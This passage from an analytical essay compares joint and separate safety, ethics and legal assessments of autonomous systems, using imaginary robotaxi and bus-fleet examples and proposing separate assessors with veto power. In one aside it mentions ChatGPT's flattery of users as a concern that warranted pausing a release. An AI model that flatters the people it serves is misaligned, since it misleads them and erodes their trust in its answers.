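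Porter and colleagues treat safety as part of ethics, because avoiding harm is an ethical aim, so they do not add ethics to a finished safety assessment. Their argument has three main modules, covering benefits, harms and human autonomy. Harms include discrimination, anxiety and loss of privacy as well as physical injury. Autonomy includes whether people can consent to the system, avoid it or stop it. In each module, assessors record the effects on each group, such as passengers, pedestrians and taxi drivers.

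The results go into a final module on justice. A team first looks for groups that bear risk without any benefit, receive only a small benefit and no compensation, or lose too much control. If the team can't correct these problems, the system should not go into use. The team then checks whether the system would reinforce existing inequalities, for example by replacing cheap transport with a service that disabled people cannot use. Finally, specialists and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, use reflective equilibrium to agree on the overall distribution. Another module supports the rest by requiring assessors to state their reasons and evidence clearly.

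Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robotaxi service. Its approval might depend on retraining human taxi drivers. It might also depend on publishing air quality figures and reconsidering the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. A hazard analysis of the car would probably not identify either condition.

### Choosing a fleet for an imaginary city

McDermid and colleagues worked through a fuller example, in which a city council wants to replace 50 diesel buses with driverless electric vehicles. The buses provide 250,000 passenger-kilometres of travel a day, meaning the distance travelled added up over all passengers. The council considers three fleets:

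- Fleet A has 250 two-seat cars and 250 four-seat cars.
- Fleet B has 125 of each and 25 buses.
- Fleet C has 175 shuttles, each carrying up to eight passengers who share the ride.

The table combines their results. N means no substantial change, and two signs mean a larger gain or loss than one sign. Blue badge holders are people with mobility needs who have a special parking permit.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
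|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rank | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon footprint per day | 11,250 kg | 21,750 kg | 11,500 kg |
| Transport for lone travellers | ++ | + | N |
| Transport for large families | −− | − | + |
| Transport for families with young children | − | − | + |
| Transport for blue badge holders | −− | −− | N |
| Transport for over-60s with free travel | ++ | ++ | + |
| Jobs for bus drivers | −− | − | −− |
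| Jobs for maintenance staff | ++ | + | + |
| Autonomy of lone travellers | ++ | + | − |
| Autonomy of large families | −− | − | + |
| Autonomy of families with young children | −− | − | N |
| Autonomy of blue badge holders | −− | − | − |
| Autonomy of over-60s with free travel | N | N | N |

A fleet must meet minimum standards before anyone weighs it against the others. Fleet B emits an average of 87 grams of carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre, so it would meet a limit of 100 grams but not one of 50. The council might also rule out Fleet C if people travelling alone at night had no control over who shared their shuttle. In the example, all three fleets go through to the justice module.

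McDermid and colleagues find Fleet C as good as or better than the others on most measures. But it has significant disadvantages for bus drivers, and it gives blue badge holders and lone travellers less autonomy than the present buses do. They suggest retraining the drivers, letting blue badge holders drive into the centre and adding some small cars for people who want to travel alone.

A simple total would hide these problems. If each plus adds one point and each minus subtracts one, Fleet A scores −5, Fleet B −3 and Fleet C +1. Fleet C scores highest, but the total doesn't show that bus drivers lose their jobs under it. Bus drivers and blue badge holders lose something under every fleet. A council that followed Porter and colleagues' method would have to consider compensation or design changes whichever fleet it chose.

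The safety ranks are less helpful because each fleet gets a single rank that combines the risks to passengers and pedestrians. The small cars protect their passengers poorly, partly because they have little room for crumple zones, but they do less damage to pedestrians because they are light. Buses are dangerous to anyone they hit because of their weight and shape. A council member could not tell from the table whether passengers or pedestrians would bear more of the danger. The justice module can't correct this if engineers add up their results before passing them on.

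### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen would change what engineers mean by safety. Under their definitions, a system is acceptably safe only if its safety case shows that it meets every safety constraint. A limit on total risk would normally be one constraint, and others could come from law or ethics. Engineers could not use a good result on one constraint to excuse a failure on another.

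They also broaden the terms the definition depends on. Losses include harm to society from a vehicle that has not hit anything, such as a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine. Risk includes patterns of losses and how much they matter to the people affected. For example, 11 of the San Francisco fire department's 74 robotaxi reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district also has some of the busiest emergency services in the country, which probably explains part of the pattern. An assessor who examined each report separately would have no reason to consider either fact.

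A constraint can be easier to apply than a risk estimate. Koopman and Widen suggest that a robotaxi should leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, even if the robotaxi's software predicts no collision. Engineers could test this rule without calculating how much a delay would worsen each fire.

Their example of a fleet that halves total deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths shows how the change would affect a decision. The numbers below are invented, and Fleet 2 is an alternative design.

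| Deaths per year (invented) | Human drivers | Fleet 1 | Fleet 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 | 18 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 10 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 60 |

A regulator who minimised total deaths would choose Fleet 1. If the regulator instead required both fewer total deaths than with human drivers and no increase in pedestrian deaths, only Fleet 2 would meet both constraints. Choosing Fleet 2 over Fleet 1 would mean 22 fewer pedestrian deaths but 32 more deaths among other people.

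People who count every life equally have a serious objection to that choice, since ten more people die each year. A defender could answer that car passengers have no right to make themselves safer by exposing pedestrians to twice the danger. The disagreement is harder to settle if there is no Fleet 2, because rejecting Fleet 1 would then prevent none of the 100 deaths. Koopman and Widen's definitions require the regulator to confront this choice but do not determine the answer.

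The definitions also leave open who sets the constraints. Developers must identify the people whom losses might affect, but they need not give those people a vote. A company could write lenient constraints and then meet all of them, much as it can choose its own level of acceptable risk under UL 4600. Koopman and Widen call their definitions the start of a discussion.

### Newer work and the lack of real trials

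The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) has since announced a broader argument for AI safety cases, called BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded). The argument combines claims about the technology with claims about the people and organisations around it, so that assessors can consider the whole system.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also criticise many of the safety cases being developed for the most capable AI models for concentrating on whether a finished model is ready for release. They point out that aviation engineers justify an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its development, not just by the absence of crashes in tests. They want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired.

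A joint assessment can also come too late to affect basic design choices. An ethicist who joins the team a week before launch can object to a robotaxi's route past a school but can hardly change the training data or the choice of sensors.

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) uses another method from safety engineering, System Theoretic Process Analysis. Assessors list the losses people would find unacceptable, which can include a loss of fairness, and then work out which control decisions could lead to them. Zhou and Chen ask users about their ethical concerns, gather evidence on those concerns, and have experts or regulators check it. In a case study, they applied the method to software that shortlists job applicants.

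There appears to be no published case of a company or regulator using one of these joint arguments to decide whether to release a real system. The York robotaxi and city fleets are imaginary, and Feakins and colleagues based their case study on theoretical examples. McDermid and colleagues mention a real safety case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace. It shows that public authorities can use safety cases for a large policy change, but it did not join safety to a wider ethical assessment.

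Porter and colleagues say that for their method to succeed, people must be able to complete the argument, find ethical problems that other methods miss, and make changes that distribute the effects more fairly. A fair trial would give the same system to a joint team and to separate assessors, with equal time and money, and compare the problems they found. Until someone does this, the case for joining the assessments depends on reasoning and on past failures.

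### The case for separate assessments

Few people have the expertise to judge every part of a joint assessment. McDermid and colleagues accept that this is too much to expect of an ordinary engineer, and suggest training a few leaders with broad knowledge and depth in one or two fields. Mistakes are easy to make even between neighbouring specialisms. Feakins and colleagues found that an influential paper on AI safety cases recommended reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected that method. They take this as a reason for the two communities to work together more closely, whereas a defender of separation would take it as a reason to keep the assessments apart. But people can collaborate without everyone judging everything, and there is little benefit in asking a lawyer to assess a braking system.

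Separate assessors are also more independent. Burton and colleagues explain that in English law, a regulator's approval of a product does not prevent an injured person from suing the manufacturer. The court has a different job from the regulator, so it can reach a different conclusion. If a joint assessment settled both questions, a mistake in it would be harder to correct. Inside a company, an ethicist who attends every design meeting may learn more than an outsider but may also start to share the team's deadlines and loyalties.

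Accountability is clearer when each specialist signs a separate report. After an accident, investigators can establish who found the brakes acceptable and on what evidence. When 15 people sign one long argument, each may have assumed that someone else checked the brakes. Koopman and Widen cite a US military safety standard that defines acceptable risk as whatever a designated authority is willing to accept. That definition is crude as ethics, but it makes clear who has to defend the decision, which an assessment that ends in consensus may not do.

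The strongest reason for separating the assessments is that it can keep safety findings from being traded away for other benefits. Suppose an engineer reports that a driverless shuttle's brakes are unreliable below freezing, but the shuttle would also reduce pollution and let disabled residents travel more cheaply. In a joint discussion, colleagues could weigh the brake fault against these benefits, or press the engineer to call it "minor" so that the group can agree. If the engineer wrote a separate report, its conclusion would not depend on how useful the shuttle was. Porter and colleagues accept part of this argument, quoting the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

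A separate report protects a safety finding from later bargaining, but values still shape the assessor's choices about uncertain evidence, as in Douglas's dioxin example. Assessors therefore need to disclose those choices and show how a different one would change the result.

### Objections to a joint argument

Joint assessments also make it harder to say whose values should count, and the York proposals differ on this. Burton and colleagues want moral judges who would not gain personally from the outcome, whereas Porter and colleagues want the affected groups to take part. A wheelchair user who needs a robotaxi would gain from its approval but might also know the most about its faults, so excluding her for having an interest would be a mistake.

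Porter and colleagues try to deal with self-interest by using the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea of reasonable rejection. Participants must look for an arrangement that others with the same aim could accept, and cannot reject every arrangement that disadvantages them. An independent person, such as an ethicist, keeps the discussion focused on that aim. But somebody must still decide when a rejection is reasonable. A bus driver who would lose her job under Fleet A has a good reason to object, and people may disagree about whether an offer of retraining answers her objection. If the company appoints and pays the ethicist, the driver also has reason to doubt the ethicist's independence.

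This objection applies to separate assessments too, because a company that decides for itself how much risk is acceptable has already decided whose values count. Joining the assessments makes that decision easier to see but no more legitimate. Elected bodies can help by setting some limits in advance, as the German parliament did when it banned ranking people by personal characteristics.

The effects are also hard to compare because they have no common unit. McDermid and colleagues note that accident rates and air pollution need different measures, as do physical and mental harm. Their plus and minus signs avoid a false conversion into money or points, but don't show whether keeping large families together matters more than letting a woman travel alone at night. Separate assessments don't solve this either, because they leave the comparison to readers of the reports, who may make it without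 explaining how.

The practical objection, that a joint argument could become too long for anyone to check properly, is harder to answer. In their robotaxi example, Porter and colleagues list six groups who bear risk and about eight kinds of harm. For each harm to each group, assessors must support claims about its type, likelihood and severity, and about how they will monitor it. That makes up to 192 claims about harm alone, although many combinations would not apply. Benefits and autonomy would add more. Porter and colleagues also ask whether the assessment should include miners, factory workers and future generations. Leaving them out may hide serious harm, but including them gives reviewers less time for each claim.

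Safety engineers have had this problem with ordinary safety cases. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision already made, and cite an engineer's 2008 complaint about safety cases that sit on a shelf. They also discuss criticism from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. A company whose document has to end with the word "acceptable" has a reason to look for evidence that supports it. Adding chapters on justice would not remove that reason, and the claims in those chapters would be harder to test.

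### Separate reports with the power to block a release

A compromise would keep the technical, ethical and legal assessments separate but require the same definition of harm in all three. Each assessor could block a release. Engineers would also have to give the other assessors their results for each affected group before combining them into a total.

For Fleet 1, the engineer would report 50 deaths in total, including 40 pedestrian deaths. The ethicist could then block the release until someone justified the increase in pedestrian deaths or produced a design like Fleet 2. The lawyer would check whether the law allowed that increase and whether the cars obeyed traffic rules. No assessor would have to convert the others' findings into a common score.

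The middle course is close to the proposals for joining the assessments. In the city example, a fleet had to pass minimum standards before the council compared its benefits, and a constraint in Koopman and Widen's sense is a power to block, written down in advance. The main difference is that one team, probably the developer's, could write a joint argument and also decide that every condition had been met, whereas under the middle course the people who judge the conditions work separately and each can say no.

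The shared definition of harm is necessary because extra vetoes cannot catch a problem that nobody has to consider, such as a blocked fire engine. The definition can also give more than one assessor a chance to notice the problem. If three assessors work independently and each has a 50% chance of noticing it, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will. In practice, the chance would be lower because all three might rely on the same incomplete data from the engineers.

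Giving more assessors a veto also means that more good releases will be blocked by mistake. If three assessors each wrongly block 10% of good releases, and their mistakes are independent, about 27% of good releases will be blocked by at least one of them. Delay can lead to deaths when the new system is safer than the old one. Assessors also have a personal reason to be too cautious, since people will blame them for a harmful release but probably not for crashes that an earlier release would have prevented.

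Companies could limit these drawbacks by requiring the assessor to state in writing which harm is unacceptable, who would suffer it and what evidence or change would lift the block. A vague concern could justify a short pause for tests, as it should have done with ChatGPT's flattery, but not an indefinite one. A named senior person might be allowed to overrule some kinds of block by giving written reasons. Nobody in the company should be able to overrule a block imposed because a release is illegal, although lawyers can disagree about what the law requires and may need a regulator or court to decide.

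The assessors would still depend on the company for their salaries and much of their information. McDermid and colleagues mention that Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation suggested making the "safe and ethical operating concept" for an automated vehicle public. If companies also had to report every block and every decision to overrule one to a regulator, the regulator could investigate before an accident instead of reconstructing the dispute afterwards.
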